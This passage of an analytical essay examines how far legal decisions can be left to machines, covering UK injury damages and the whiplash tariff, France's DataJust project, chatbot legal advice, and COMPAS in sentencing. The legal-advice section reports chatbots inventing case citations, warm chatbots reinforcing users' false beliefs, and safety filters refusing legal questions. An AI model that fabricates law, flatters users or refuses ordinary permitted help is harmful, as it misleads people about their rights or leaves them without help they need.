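| Choosing whom to investigate | Machine informs |
| Deciding from mismatched records that someone owes money | Machine informs |
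| Finding fraud | Machine informs |
| Choosing how much of an overpayment to reclaim | Machine informs |

Before stopping a benefit because a claimant has not replied, an official should at least try to reach the claimant another way. When a machine helps choose whom to investigate, the investigator needs to know why it picked the case, and the agency needs to include some randomly chosen cases to test the selection.

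A routine pension or benefit award therefore belongs on the fourth step, where a machine decides and a human hears any appeal. Robodebt shows that an appeal must do more than correct one person's result. When a tribunal finds the method unlawful, the agency should have to stop using it until a court rules, and then reopen every case it decided the same way, including those of people who never complained. None of these decisions belongs on the fifth step, because even a simple calculation can mistakenly use another person's payslip.

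## Damages and small money claims

Vos put injury damages next to pensions at the mechanical end of his spectrum. In Sydney, he added medical negligence damages and the valuation of shares in some company disputes to his examples of "largely algorithmic" decisions. Part of an injury award resembles a pension calculation, but the rest compensates for pain, and courts have no formula for that.

### Lost earnings

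Suppose Nadia, a bus driver, can never work again after a crash. She would have earned £20,000 a year after tax for another 20 years. An English court multiplies her yearly loss by a number slightly different from 20, because she receives the money now and can invest it. If r is the yearly return she can expect above inflation and n is the number of years, then roughly:

multiplier = (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−n</sup>)/r

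The Lord Chancellor, the government's justice minister, sets r. Since January 2025 it has been 0.5% in England and Wales, which gives a multiplier of about 19.0 and an award of about £380,000. Under the previous rate of −0.25%, the multiplier would have been about 20.5 and the award about £411,000. Courts normally use official actuarial tables, which also allow for the chance that Nadia would have died or lost her job before retiring.

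A program can do all of this, but somebody has to give it Nadia's yearly loss. If she had been about to become a depot manager on £26,000 a year after tax, the award would rise by about £114,000. Her employer's records may show that she had applied for the job, but a judge has to decide whether she would have got it and kept it. When the future is too uncertain for this calculation to be reliable, judges sometimes award a round sum instead.

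### Pain and suffering

Judges value pain by looking at past awards for similar injuries. The Judicial College, which trains judges in England and Wales, publishes guidelines that give a range of sums for each type of injury. A judge finds the closest description and chooses a figure in the range based on how bad the pain was, how long it lasted and what it stopped the person doing.

As with Ruth's repayment, no later event can show that the amount was right. The only way to test the damages a machine sets for a knee injury is to check how close they are to other awards.

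For whiplash, a common injury in road accidents, Parliament replaced most of this comparison with a rule that sets a fixed sum based on how long the injury lasts, up to two years. The Ministry of Justice's *The whiplash tariff and guidance on minor psychological injuries* (2025) gives the amounts for accidents on or after 31 May 2025.

| Duration | Whiplash only | With minor psychological injury |
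|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | £275 | £300 |
| Over 3, up to 6 months | £565 | £595 |
| Over 6, up to 9 months | £965 | £1,025 |
| Over 9, up to 12 months | £1,510 | £1,595 |
| Over 12, up to 15 months | £2,335 | £2,435 |
| Over 15, up to 18 months | £3,445 | £3,550 |
| Over 18, up to 24 months | £4,830 | £4,975 |

A computer can look up a figure in this table, but the duration comes from a medical expert, who has to forecast how long the symptoms will last. One extra day, from nine months to nine months and a day, adds £545 to the award. *The Whiplash Injury Regulations 2021* (2021) also let a court add up to 20% in exceptional circumstances, which is a standard that calls for judgment.

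### A neck and a knee

Suppose Owen has whiplash for ten months, with some anxiety about driving, and the same crash also injured his knee. The tariff covers the neck and the anxiety but not the knee. In *Hassam v Rabot* (2024), the UK Supreme Court decided how to combine the two. Wiss-Carline (2026), in *Hassam and another v Rabot and another [2024] UKSC 11*, sets out the steps, which for Owen would be:

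1. Find the tariff amount, £1,595.
2. Value the knee as if it were the only injury. Suppose the judge decides on £2,600.
3. Add them to get £4,195.
4. Step back and consider whether both injuries caused some of the same suffering. If they did, deduct something so that Owen doesn't receive compensation for it twice, and take the deduction from the money for the knee.
5. Check that the total is no lower than the £2,600 he would have received for the knee alone.

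The final check limits the judge's deduction to £1,595, so Owen will receive between £2,600 and £4,195. The exact amount depends on step 4, which the court said judges should approach in "a rough and ready way".

The two claims that reached the Supreme Court show how much the deduction can vary. O'Connor and Ellis (2024) report in *Hassam v Rabot* that the first judge valued Mr Rabot's injuries at £1,390 and £2,500 and awarded him £3,100, a deduction of about 20%. She valued Mr Briggs's injuries at £840 and £3,000 but awarded him £2,800, less than his non-whiplash injuries were worth alone. The Court of Appeal raised this to £3,500, a deduction of about 9%. The same percentages would give Owen about £3,340 or £3,820.

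A programmer might instead measure the deductions against the tariff amount. They would then be 57% and 40%, and Owen would receive about £3,290 or £3,550. The judge should ask how far Owen's neck and knee kept him from the same activities at the same time, and neither method measures that.

Vos dissented in that case in the Court of Appeal. He would have started with the tariff amount and added money only for suffering that the other injuries caused separately. If the knee caused £700 worth of separate suffering, Owen would receive £2,295, which is less than he would get if he left his neck out of the claim. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach. Wiss-Carline explains that one reason was that it required unrealistic precision about which injury had caused which suffering.

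This makes it harder to argue that damages are largely algorithmic. A machine could make rough deductions, perhaps more evenly than judges do, but it can't find an exact division because none exists. The problem is common. In the last quarter of 2023, 43,159 claims on the official portal for low-value injuries (66.7%) involved both whiplash and another injury. According to *Supreme Court ruling on the correct approach for assessing PSLA*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, insurers worry that people will add spurious injuries to escape the tariff. Someone then has to decide whether the other injury, such as Owen's knee pain, is real.

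### How much human awards vary

The best argument for a machine, apart from speed, is that people value similar injuries differently. Deleris (2020), an official at the French justice ministry, wrote in *Datajust* that compensation in France varies widely.

In *Valuing Life and Limb in Tort* (1989), Randall Bovbjerg, Frank Sloan and James Blumstein studied American jury awards and found that the severity of the injury explained only about two-fifths of the variation in amount. Some of the rest was reasonable, since two people with equally severe injuries may have lost very different incomes. English judges have the guidelines, so their awards probably vary less than those of American juries.

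Giving the same file to several people is a better test. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that did this with its claims adjusters, who estimate what claims will cost. The typical difference between two adjusters was 43% of the average of their two figures. If one estimated £4,000, the other might estimate £6,200. The adjusters all worked for one company and were not judges, but they estimated claims every day.

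A machine that always gave the same figure for the same file would remove this lottery. Its figures could still be wrong, since a table that awarded everyone £1,000 would also be consistent. The whiplash tariff gives a violinist who can't play for ten months the same as someone who hardly notices the injury, unless a judge finds the violinist's circumstances exceptional. Claimants' representatives also think the amounts are far too low, according to Pump Court Chambers (2025). New Law Journal's *Claimants win out in hybrid whiplash compensation test case* (2024) notes that courts generally award more for whiplash when the tariff doesn't apply.

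A good estimate can help injured people even if no machine decides anything. Owen can't easily tell whether an offer of £1,800 for his knee injury is too low, because he doesn't have an insurer's experience of thousands of similar injuries. Insurers have used software to value injuries since the 1990s. One well-known program, Colossus, gives an injury points for its severity, and the insurer uses past settlements to adjust how much the points are worth. In 2010 the American insurer Allstate agreed to pay US$10 million after state regulators criticised how it had managed the program. If only insurers have such estimates, they have an advantage when negotiating with claimants.

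### What happened to DataJust

In March 2020 the French government authorised DataJust, a two-year project that would use past judgments to build an official guide to injury compensation, so that everyone would have the same estimate. The guide was meant to inform judges and encourage settlements. In a reply to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, the justice minister said the guide was aimed at non-financial harm such as suffering and disfigurement, so it dealt with the less mechanical part of an award.

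*DataJust* (2022), a presentation by the Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau, the ministry department in charge, describes how the team collected court decisions from 2017 to 2019. Six lawyers marked up the texts so that a program could learn to find the victim's injuries and, for each type of harm, the sums that each side had proposed and the judge had awarded.

The sums awarded were often misleading. Suppose a court values an injury at €20,000 but finds the victim 25% to blame, and awards €15,000. A program that treats €15,000 as the value of the injury will give the next victim too little, even if she did nothing wrong. The same problem arises when several people share liability, or when a doctor's mistake deprived a patient only of a chance of recovery. The team dealt with this by entering the full value by hand. Some judgments also left out the victim's date of birth, and some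 awarded money for harms missing from the standard French list, such as the shock of suffering a medical complication without having been warned of the risk.

ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported that the ministry dropped the project on 13 January 2022, two weeks after France's highest administrative court upheld the decree behind it. Later that month, in *Justice prédictive DataJust*, member of parliament Hetzel (2022) asked the minister to explain. His question lapsed on 21 June, when the parliamentary term ended. That day, the ministry told a meeting on injury law that the system had needed heavy human supervision, that each decision contained many details to extract, and that there were too few decisions. It said the available techniques could not guarantee reliable results.

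A current language model would probably be much better at noticing that a victim was partly to blame, which would remove one of DataJust's problems. French interest has also revived. In April 2026, Vos welcomed a recent report on AI and civil justice from Le Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank. The report recommended considering algorithmic systems, including AI, for compensation cases such as personal injury. According to Vos, the Club saw assessing damages as very much a mechanical exercise once a machine has access to every relevant recent court decision.

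### What past awards leave out

Most claims never produce a court decision, because the parties settle. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the cases that reach trial aren't typical, because people tend to settle unless they disagree strongly about the likely result. DataJust's sample was even narrower because it used only appeal decisions, which ActuIA described as a source of bias.

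Suppose 1,000 people injure a knee as badly as Owen did. Of these, 960 settle for an average of £2,400 and 40 go to trial, where judges award an average of £3,500. A model trained on judgments would estimate the injury's value at £3,500, although the average payment was only £2,444. Adding the settlements to the training data wouldn't necessarily improve the model, because some people needed money quickly and accepted less than their claim was worth to avoid the risk and delay of a trial. The model's estimates would then be too low for those claims.

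Past awards can also reflect prejudice. In American courts, experts have often estimated what an injured child would have earned from averages for people of the same sex or race. In *G.M.M. v Kimpson* (2015), the defence argued that a boy harmed by lead paint was unlikely to have earned an advanced degree because he was Hispanic. The federal judge refused to reduce the damages on that basis. A model trained on older awards might make the same reduction without anyone arguing for it, so a judge would have no argument to reject. In England, the guidelines also gave higher ranges for facial scars on women than on men until the mid-2010s.

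Awards also need to change. In *Heil v Rankin* (2000), the Court of Appeal decided that English damages for serious injuries had become too low. It raised the highest awards by about a third and did not change those below £10,000. A model trained on awards from the 1990s would have kept predicting the old amounts, and it would have been accurate by the only available measure, which is agreement with past judges.

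People can freeze awards too. The whiplash amounts stayed the same for four years until ministers raised them by about 14% to 15% in May 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *Whiplash Injury (Amendment) Regulations 2025 Debate* (2025), the next review is due in 2027. But everyone can see the amounts in the table and blame a minister when they fall behind prices. If a model's awards fall behind, people are unlikely to notice unless somebody has the duty to check.

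### How to test a model

In *Regression Applied to Legal Judgments to Predict Compensation for Immaterial Damage* (2023), Dal Pont and colleagues tried to predict how much Brazilian judges had awarded airline passengers for non-financial harm. They used text-analysis programs simpler than today's language models. Adding facts picked out by a legal expert improved the predictions markedly, and the researchers considered the best program's errors acceptable for legal use.

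However, their programs worked from the text of judgments, which judges write after hearing the case and deciding which facts matter and whom to believe. A machine that replaced the judge would have to start from the medical reports and the two sides' conflicting accounts.

A fair test of a language model would therefore give it those original documents and have two judges value each file separately. If the judges' valuations typically differed by £600, and the model's differed from each judge's by no more than that, the model would agree with the judges as well as they agree with each other. The test should also report results by sex and ethnic group.

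### Who was at fault

Even if the estimate of £3,500 is accurate, Owen is entitled to nothing unless he shows that the other driver caused his injuries. If each driver swears that the light was green, the dispute is about whom to believe.

Judges have turned some parts of liability into rules. A court can reduce damages by whatever it thinks "just and equitable" if the injured person was partly to blame. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), the Court of Appeal set standard reductions for people who don't wear a seat belt, of 25% if the belt would have prevented the injury and 15% if it would have made the injury considerably less severe. A program could apply those percentages, but a court chose them and gave reasons, and somebody still has to decide what the belt would have done in each crash.

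An accusation of dishonesty is more serious. If a claimant has been fundamentally dishonest, an English court must normally dismiss the whole claim, including any genuine part. Suppose Owen told a doctor that he couldn't walk far, and the insurer has a video of him at a football match. He may have lied, or the video may show him on a good day. As with Michigan's fraud findings, the records alone aren't enough to tell which.

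### Small claims that machines already handle

eBay's dispute system is quick partly because the company already has much of the evidence. Vos says it decides disputes within 24 hours. If a buyer complains that a kettle never arrived, eBay can check the payment and the courier's tracking record. It can also refund the buyer itself, whereas someone who wins in court may struggle to get the money. The disputes that end without human intervention presumably include many in which the seller simply agreed to a refund, so they don't show that a machine judged that many arguments correctly. A court that copied the software would still lack eBay's records and its control over payment.

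The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator handles small construction disputes, in which the contract and invoices often fix most of the figures and the parties are likely to be businesses. According to Vos, the association announced it in December 2025, but he couldn't tell whether the limit on claims was US$25,000 or US$50,000. The time saved depends on how thoroughly the human arbitrator tests the reasoning in each draft award. The losing side might resist paying by arguing that a machine-made award is contrary to public policy. In August 2026, Vos was still waiting to see how popular such schemes would become.

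Many consumer claims have the same mixture of rule and standard as Owen's. An airline that delivers passengers several hours late may owe each of them a fixed sum based on the length of the flight, and records show when it landed. But the airline owes nothing if the delay resulted from "extraordinary circumstances" that it couldn't have avoided. In *Lipton v BA Cityflyer* (2024), the UK Supreme Court upheld a couple's claim for €250 each after their pilot fell ill. The decision settled the question for other passengers whose crew fall ill. If a machine's decisions on small claims were final because the sums are small, no case like that could reach a court.

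A small sum can also have large consequences. *Legal Futures* reported in *Vos eyes machine-made decisions for property disputes* that Vos considers AI "ideally suited" to sorting out payment records in rent disputes. In England, a court must normally evict a private tenant who owes at least three months' rent. If the rent is £1,000 a month and the landlord has credited a £100 payment to the wrong account, a tenant who owes £2,950 may appear to owe £3,050 and could lose her home as a result. Vos left open whether society would want a machine to decide who can stay in their home.

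### Placing the decisions

| Part of the decision | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|
| Calculating lost earnings from agreed facts | Machine decides with appeal to a human |
| Applying the whiplash tariff to an agreed duration | Machine decides with appeal to a human |
| Deciding what someone would have earned | Machine informs |
| Valuing other pain and suffering, including any deduction for overlap | Machine recommends and human decides |
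| Deciding liability, disputed medical evidence or honesty | Machine informs |
| Small consumer claims with agreed records and a clear rule | Machine decides with appeal to a human |
| Small business disputes decided on documents | Machine recommends and human decides |
| Evicting a tenant for unpaid rent | Machine informs |

The fourth step would need legislation and both sides' free consent where a court now decides. Awards for pain and suffering from minor injuries could move up to that step if a model passed the test with two judges and both sides agreed to use it. Until then, a judge should decide how much to award for Owen's knee injury before seeing the machine's figure, and explain any large difference between the two amounts.

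Machines can decide a greater share of small consumer claims because the rule is often clear and waiting for a judge can cost more than the claim is worth. Claimants must still be able to appeal to a court that can change the law, as the Liptons did with their €250 claims. If a higher court changes an amount or a rule, the machine's operator should have to update it before it decides another case.

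## Legal advice

A passenger whose flight lands hours late gets no compensation if she doesn't know that the airline may owe it. Many people now ask chatbots about problems like hers. They can ignore the answer or ask a lawyer. As Vos noted, advice alone doesn't change anyone's rights.

But people act on advice and can't always undo what they've done. In England, someone injured in an accident normally has three years to start a claim, while someone suing over a broken contract has six. If a chatbot tells the injured person she has six years, she may miss the deadline and lose her claim before a judge sees the case.

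Legal advice from a machine resembles the third step on the five-step scale, where a machine recommends and a human decides. The human here is the client, who has full authority to reject the advice but may be unable to judge it, since she asked because she didn't know the law.

She could pay a lawyer to check the answer. Suppose that costs £250 and one chatbot answer in ten is wrong. A reliable check is worth the money if a wrong answer would cost her more than £2,500. It is clearly worth it for someone about to lose her home, but she may not have £250.

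### Who asks chatbots for advice

JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 respondents had been in a legal dispute in the past two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it.

Seventy-seven people shared their conversations. They asked about deposits, dismissals and faulty goods, and often wanted a letter drafted or improved. One pasted an email from their solicitor and asked for it in "normal person language". Another, contacted by a bailiff, wanted a script for the phone call.

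Only 6% of the chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users consulted 3.7 sources of help on average, compared with 1.9 for other people with disputes, but they were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). They were younger and more likely to be male and in work. Among people with a recent legal problem, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. The real age gap is probably wider, because the survey used an online panel and missed people who are never online.

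The researchers haven't yet assessed whether the chatbots' answers were right. They have reason for concern because many users wanted comfort as well as information, and JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI for advice* (2026) cites evidence that chatbots designed to be warm are more likely to reinforce false beliefs.

### Whether anyone checks the answers

People who consult several sources don't necessarily check one against another. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, analysed 153 Reddit discussions in which people described using AI for a legal problem. In only 17.3% did the user describe checking the advice themselves, for example with a lawyer, an official source or a second chatbot. In 19.6%, the user asked other Reddit users to assess the advice while it could still affect what they did. Most described neither, though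 some may have checked without mentioning it.

The quality of help from strangers depended on where people asked. In legal forums, 65.9% of replies discussed the substance of the problem, but posts received only 2.5 replies on average. Posts in technology forums received an average of 38.4 replies, of which 11.3% were substantive.

Users who described a clear result reported about 20 good ones for every bad one. This ratio may overstate the benefits, since people may prefer to post about their successes, and someone who missed a deadline may never learn that the chatbot was to blame. Still, some of the benefits were probably real. One landlord reportedly waived a fee minutes after receiving a formal letter that cited the law. Success stories were less common when the other side had a lawyer (25.8%) than when neither side did (50%), perhaps because a lawyer can tell whether an impressive letter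 is correct.

### How the machines compare with lawyers

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) compared four AI products with a group of American lawyers on the same 200 legal research questions. Assessors who didn't know who had written each answer gave the products overall scores of 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (Scott, 2025) reports accuracy scores of 80% for the AI products and 71% for the lawyers.

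The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, mainly where the answer depended on context or judgment. They may have lost marks for brevity, since their answers left out some of the points on the marking sheet. Neither side could ask follow-up questions, which a lawyer would normally do first.

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), updated in August, uses a stricter test. An answer passes only if it includes every element that practising lawyers consider necessary, about nine on average. A missing element could be the exception that defeats a client's claim. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, earned 90.58% of the available marks but passed on only 55.29% of the questions. A model can earn most of the marks and still fail many questions because a single omission fails an answer. If each of nine elements independently had a 90.58% chance of appearing, only about 41%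 of answers would be complete.

Claude Opus 5 gave passing answers to only 40.9% of the family law questions. It took about 31 minutes per question and could search legal databases, whereas someone using a free chatbot usually gets an answer within seconds, often from a weaker model. No lawyers took the test, so we don't know whether they would have passed more often.

Results also depend on the form of the question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but its written answers, which are closer to what a client would ask for, scored about 0.45 out of 1 on an automatic measure of correctness.

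People without lawyers also don't write questions the way lawyers do. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) point out that in a typical test, a lawyer has already selected and ordered the relevant facts. People without lawyers bury important facts in a long story or leave them out. Lou and Shin cite research in which models filled in missing facts with assumptions 41.1% of the time. When they made a sample of exam questions more like messages from unrepresented people, all three models they tested did worse. Newer tests such as *DLawBench* (2026) measure whether a model can draw the missing facts out of a client, which is closer to what a tenant or an employee needs.

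### Trusting the better-sounding answer

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments with 288 people in Britain. In the first two, participants read advice about traffic, planning and property problems, half of it from lawyers and half from ChatGPT, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on it. One group that didn't know the source gave ChatGPT's advice 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74, and a second gave 7.08 and 6.82. Participants who knew the source gave 7.42 and 7.30, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Knowing that a lawyer had written the advice seems to have made people more willing to act on it, but only enough to bring its ratings roughly level with ChatGPT's.

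The ratings measured confidence, which can be misplaced. In one case, a council had told a homeowner to build a plain timber fence instead of a metal one. ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property has special protection. A homeowner who found ChatGPT's answer more convincing might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

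One respondent in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) would never rely on AI in a legal dispute, while another would use it to find points they had overlooked. This is probably the safer way to use a chatbot, because a person can look up a point before relying on it.

### False citations

Early language models were notorious for making up law. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that general chatbots gave false information on 58% to 82% of legal queries, and *Hallucination-Free* (2025) found rates of 17% to 33% for specialist research tools. Developers have since replaced the systems tested.

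More recently, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight models on 92 drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations from GPT-5.1 would have roughly an even chance of containing a false one. OpenAI has since released several other models, which may do better or worse.

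Liu and colleagues counted only cases that didn't exist or whose names and references didn't match, so they would not have counted a real case that didn't support the argument. They also identified more than 1,000 court filings with false citations, and the number was still growing.

Software can catch the crudest errors. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5, when it could search legal databases, caught every non-existent case planted in a set of legal documents and 84% of the misdescribed ones. But the overall results imply that only about half of the citations it flagged contained a planted error. A lawyer can check each flagged citation in a subscription database, but most people representing themselves don't have access to one.

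### Who may give legal advice

In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves certain work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people and firms. General legal advice isn't reserved, so a company doesn't need a licence to offer a chatbot that explains tenancy law.

Garfield.Law needed authorisation because it takes small debt claims through the courts. The Solicitors Regulation Authority announced in May 2025 that it had approved the firm, the first to provide its services through AI. The system must get the client's approval before each step. It can't propose case law, which the regulator considers a high-risk area for language models. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance, so a client harmed by a mistake has somebody to claim against.

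Ubergizmo's *AI And Human Lawyers Team Up To Win Debt Dispute* (2026) describes how a consultant used the AI service Garfield to recover £7,000 for about £400, with a human lawyer at the hearing. Garfield handles claims of up to £10,000. Unpaid invoices suit this arrangement because the amount owed is usually clear and few cases depend on precedent. But Garfield helps only the creditor, and the person who receives the claim may have nothing better than a free chatbot.

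Most American states forbid anyone without a licence to apply the law to another person's particular situation, though they define this differently. According to the Stanford Legal Design Lab, lawsuits over unauthorised practice of law hampered the services of DoNotPay, which called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered DoNotPay to pay US$193,000 because it had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer.

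The dispute now extends to general chatbots. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. A New York bill, S7263, proposed to let people sue a chatbot's owner over advice that only a licensed professional may give, even if the owner had warned them that they were talking to a machine.

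Such a law would make somebody responsible, as Garfield's authorisation does. But companies might respond by refusing legal questions, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer far more than those who can. Refusals already frustrate users. Owens and colleagues found complaints about safety filters in 5.9% of the accounts from 2023 and 21.9% of those from 2025 and January 2026.

AI companies mostly put the responsibility on the user. OpenAI's terms tell people not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. Its usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid using its services for tailored legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. ChatGPT continued to answer legal questions after the revision. When a business uses Anthropic's models to give consumers legal advice, Anthropic requires a qualified professional to review the advice first. This protects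 the business's customers, but not people who ask Claude directly.

The English approach seems better for people without money, because it leaves information freely available and regulates the steps that can change someone's legal position. But a client can still lose a right by following unregulated advice, even if no firm takes a step for her. The Legal Services Board's *LSB Public Panel AI Powered Legal Services* (2026) found that the public strongly supports using AI to widen access to justice and clearly expects consumers to be protected.

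### A tenant facing eviction

Amina rents a flat in England for £900 a month and owes £2,900. In September 2026 her landlord gives her notice because she owes at least three months' rent, and she asks a chatbot what to do. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* divides legal problems like hers into tasks, including understanding the problem, doing the paperwork and reviewing a settlement.

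A chatbot can explain Amina's notice. The landlord must give her four weeks' notice, and she must owe at least £2,700 both when he gives it and at the hearing. If she pays a little over £200 and keeps up with the new rent, the judge no longer has to evict her, but may still do so on other grounds. Before May 2026 the threshold was two months' rent and the notice period was two weeks. A chatbot that used the old law would tell her to pay more than £1,100, and she might give up. The chatbot should therefore link to the current official guidance, and Amina needs a free helpline in case its answer differs from the guidance.

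Drafting a defence depends more on Amina's circumstances. By law, arrears that exist only because a Universal Credit payment for housing hasn't arrived don't count towards the threshold. If £500 of her debt is of this kind, she is below the threshold, but she may not know to mention it. The system should ask about this before it drafts anything. Mistakes about income are also a risk. One Reddit user facing eviction reported that ChatGPT had wrongly counted caregiver grants as income.

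Amina has to sign the defence as true, so she should check every fact in it, and an adviser should check the law. The court asks for a defence within 14 days, but a tenant who misses that date can still speak at the hearing. A good chatbot would immediately refer her to the free legal advice that the government funds for anyone in England and Wales who has written notice that they may lose their home, whatever their income.

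Then the landlord offers to cancel the debt if Amina leaves within a month. A chatbot can list the advantages and risks. A serious risk is that the council may decide she made herself homeless intentionally if she leaves a home she could reasonably have kept, and she could then lose her right to longer-term housing help. Whether she should accept depends on the strength of her defence, where she would go and how much more stress she can bear. Once she has handed over the keys, she can't get the flat back by appealing, so a housing adviser should talk to her before she replies.

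Even correct advice may not be enough. Malik (2026), writing for Global Voices, describes a tenant whose chatbot explains her rights and drafts a letter, but who has no institution to enforce those rights. If Amina's landlord ignored the law and changed the locks, she would need a council officer or a court to get her back in.

### Placing the advice

| Part of the advice | Degree of delegation | Fallback |
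|---|---|---|
| Explaining notice periods and other general rules | Machine informs | Current official guidance and a free helpline |
| Drafting a complaint or refund request | Machine recommends and human decides | The client can correct it or send another |
| Drafting a defence | Machine recommends and human decides | An adviser checks it before the hearing |
| Pursuing a small, documented debt | Machine recommends and human decides | A named, insured solicitor is responsible |
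| Advising whether to settle or leave a home | Machine informs | A qualified adviser speaks to the client before she agrees |

Legal advice as a whole belongs on the third step. A client can decide alone if the decision is easy to reverse, as with a refund request. Before she accepts a settlement, gives up her home or lets a deadline pass, she needs a qualified person to check the advice, and the state should pay for the check if she can't.

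## Sentencing and emotional mitigation

Unlike legal advice, a prison sentence is binding. Vos put sentencing at the far end of his spectrum when the defence relies on emotional mitigation, such as remorse or a traumatic past. But judges follow published steps when sentencing, and some of these are as mechanical as the whiplash tariff.

### From offence to final term

Judges in England and Wales must follow the Sentencing Council's guidelines unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice. Suppose Danny, who is 20, threatens a stranger with a hammer, takes her phone, and pleads guilty at his first hearing. A judge would apply the robbery guideline roughly as follows.

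| Step | Danny's case | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Offence category | He produced a weapon, but not a knife or gun, and the victim wasn't badly hurt, so blame and harm are both medium | Partly rule, partly judgment |
| Starting point | 4 years, in a range of 3 to 6 | Rule |
| Aggravation | Add 6 months for an earlier theft | Judgment |
| Mitigation | Take off 12 months for remorse, immaturity and the trauma of finding his brother dead | Judgment |
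| Guilty plea | Take off a third | Rule, once the timing of the plea is clear |
| Final term | (48 + 6 − 12) × 2/3 = 28 months | Arithmetic |

The guideline lists remorse and immaturity as mitigation but sets no number of months to deduct for either. A judge who took off 3 months instead of 12 would reach a final term of 34 months, which is 6 months longer. That difference depends on whether the judge believes Danny is sorry, and on how far his brother's death explains what he did.

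Vos's other example was a murder that followed provocation. In England and Wales, loss of control replaced provocation as a partial defence to murder in October 2010. Like provocation, it reduces murder to manslaughter. Jurors consider whether the defendant lost self-control because he feared serious violence, or because extremely grave words or acts gave him a "justifiable" sense of being seriously wronged. They also ask whether someone of his age and sex, with normal tolerance and self-restraint, might have reacted similarly. Parliament barred sexual infidelity from counting as a trigger by itself, so it has already decided that some kinds of anger deserve less sympathy. If the defence fails, the sentence is life, but the judge can still set a lower minimum term because of provocation.

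### Loomis and the secret score

American courts have used machines for a narrower part of sentencing, estimating whether the offender will commit another crime. The best-known tool, COMPAS, uses an offender's criminal file and an interview to produce risk scores from one to ten.

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and using a car without the owner's consent. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He imposed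 six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret. His expert said the sentencing court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge replied that he would have passed the same sentence without the scores.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges could use COMPAS. A score can't be the deciding factor, and the judge must have independent reasons for the sentence. Judges must also receive written warnings, including one that the company behind COMPAS hasn't disclosed how it weights the facts. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reported that the court was concerned that COMPAS's risk factors might correlate with race, and noted that Wisconsin hadn't tested the tool on its own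 population. In a separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Abrahamson added that judges must set out on the record a meaningful process of reasoning about the score.

These limits give an offender little protection. A judge who is warned that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know how much to discount it. No one can check the judge's claim that the score made no difference, because he can't sentence Loomis again without having seen it. The court could have made the company show its formula to a judge in private, as the CJEU later required of Dun & Bradstreet.

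### Two meanings of a fair score

In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Among people who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. The company that makes COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups, which can be true even when the error rates differ in this way.

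| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| Later rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Share of the high-risk who were rearrested | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Share of those not rearrested who had been labelled high-risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, yet a harmless person in Group A is four times as likely to receive it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine* that an imperfect score can't be equal on both measures unless the groups have the same underlying rate. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters more. The rates may also mislead, because an arrest depends partly on where the police look.

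### What happened when judges got the scores

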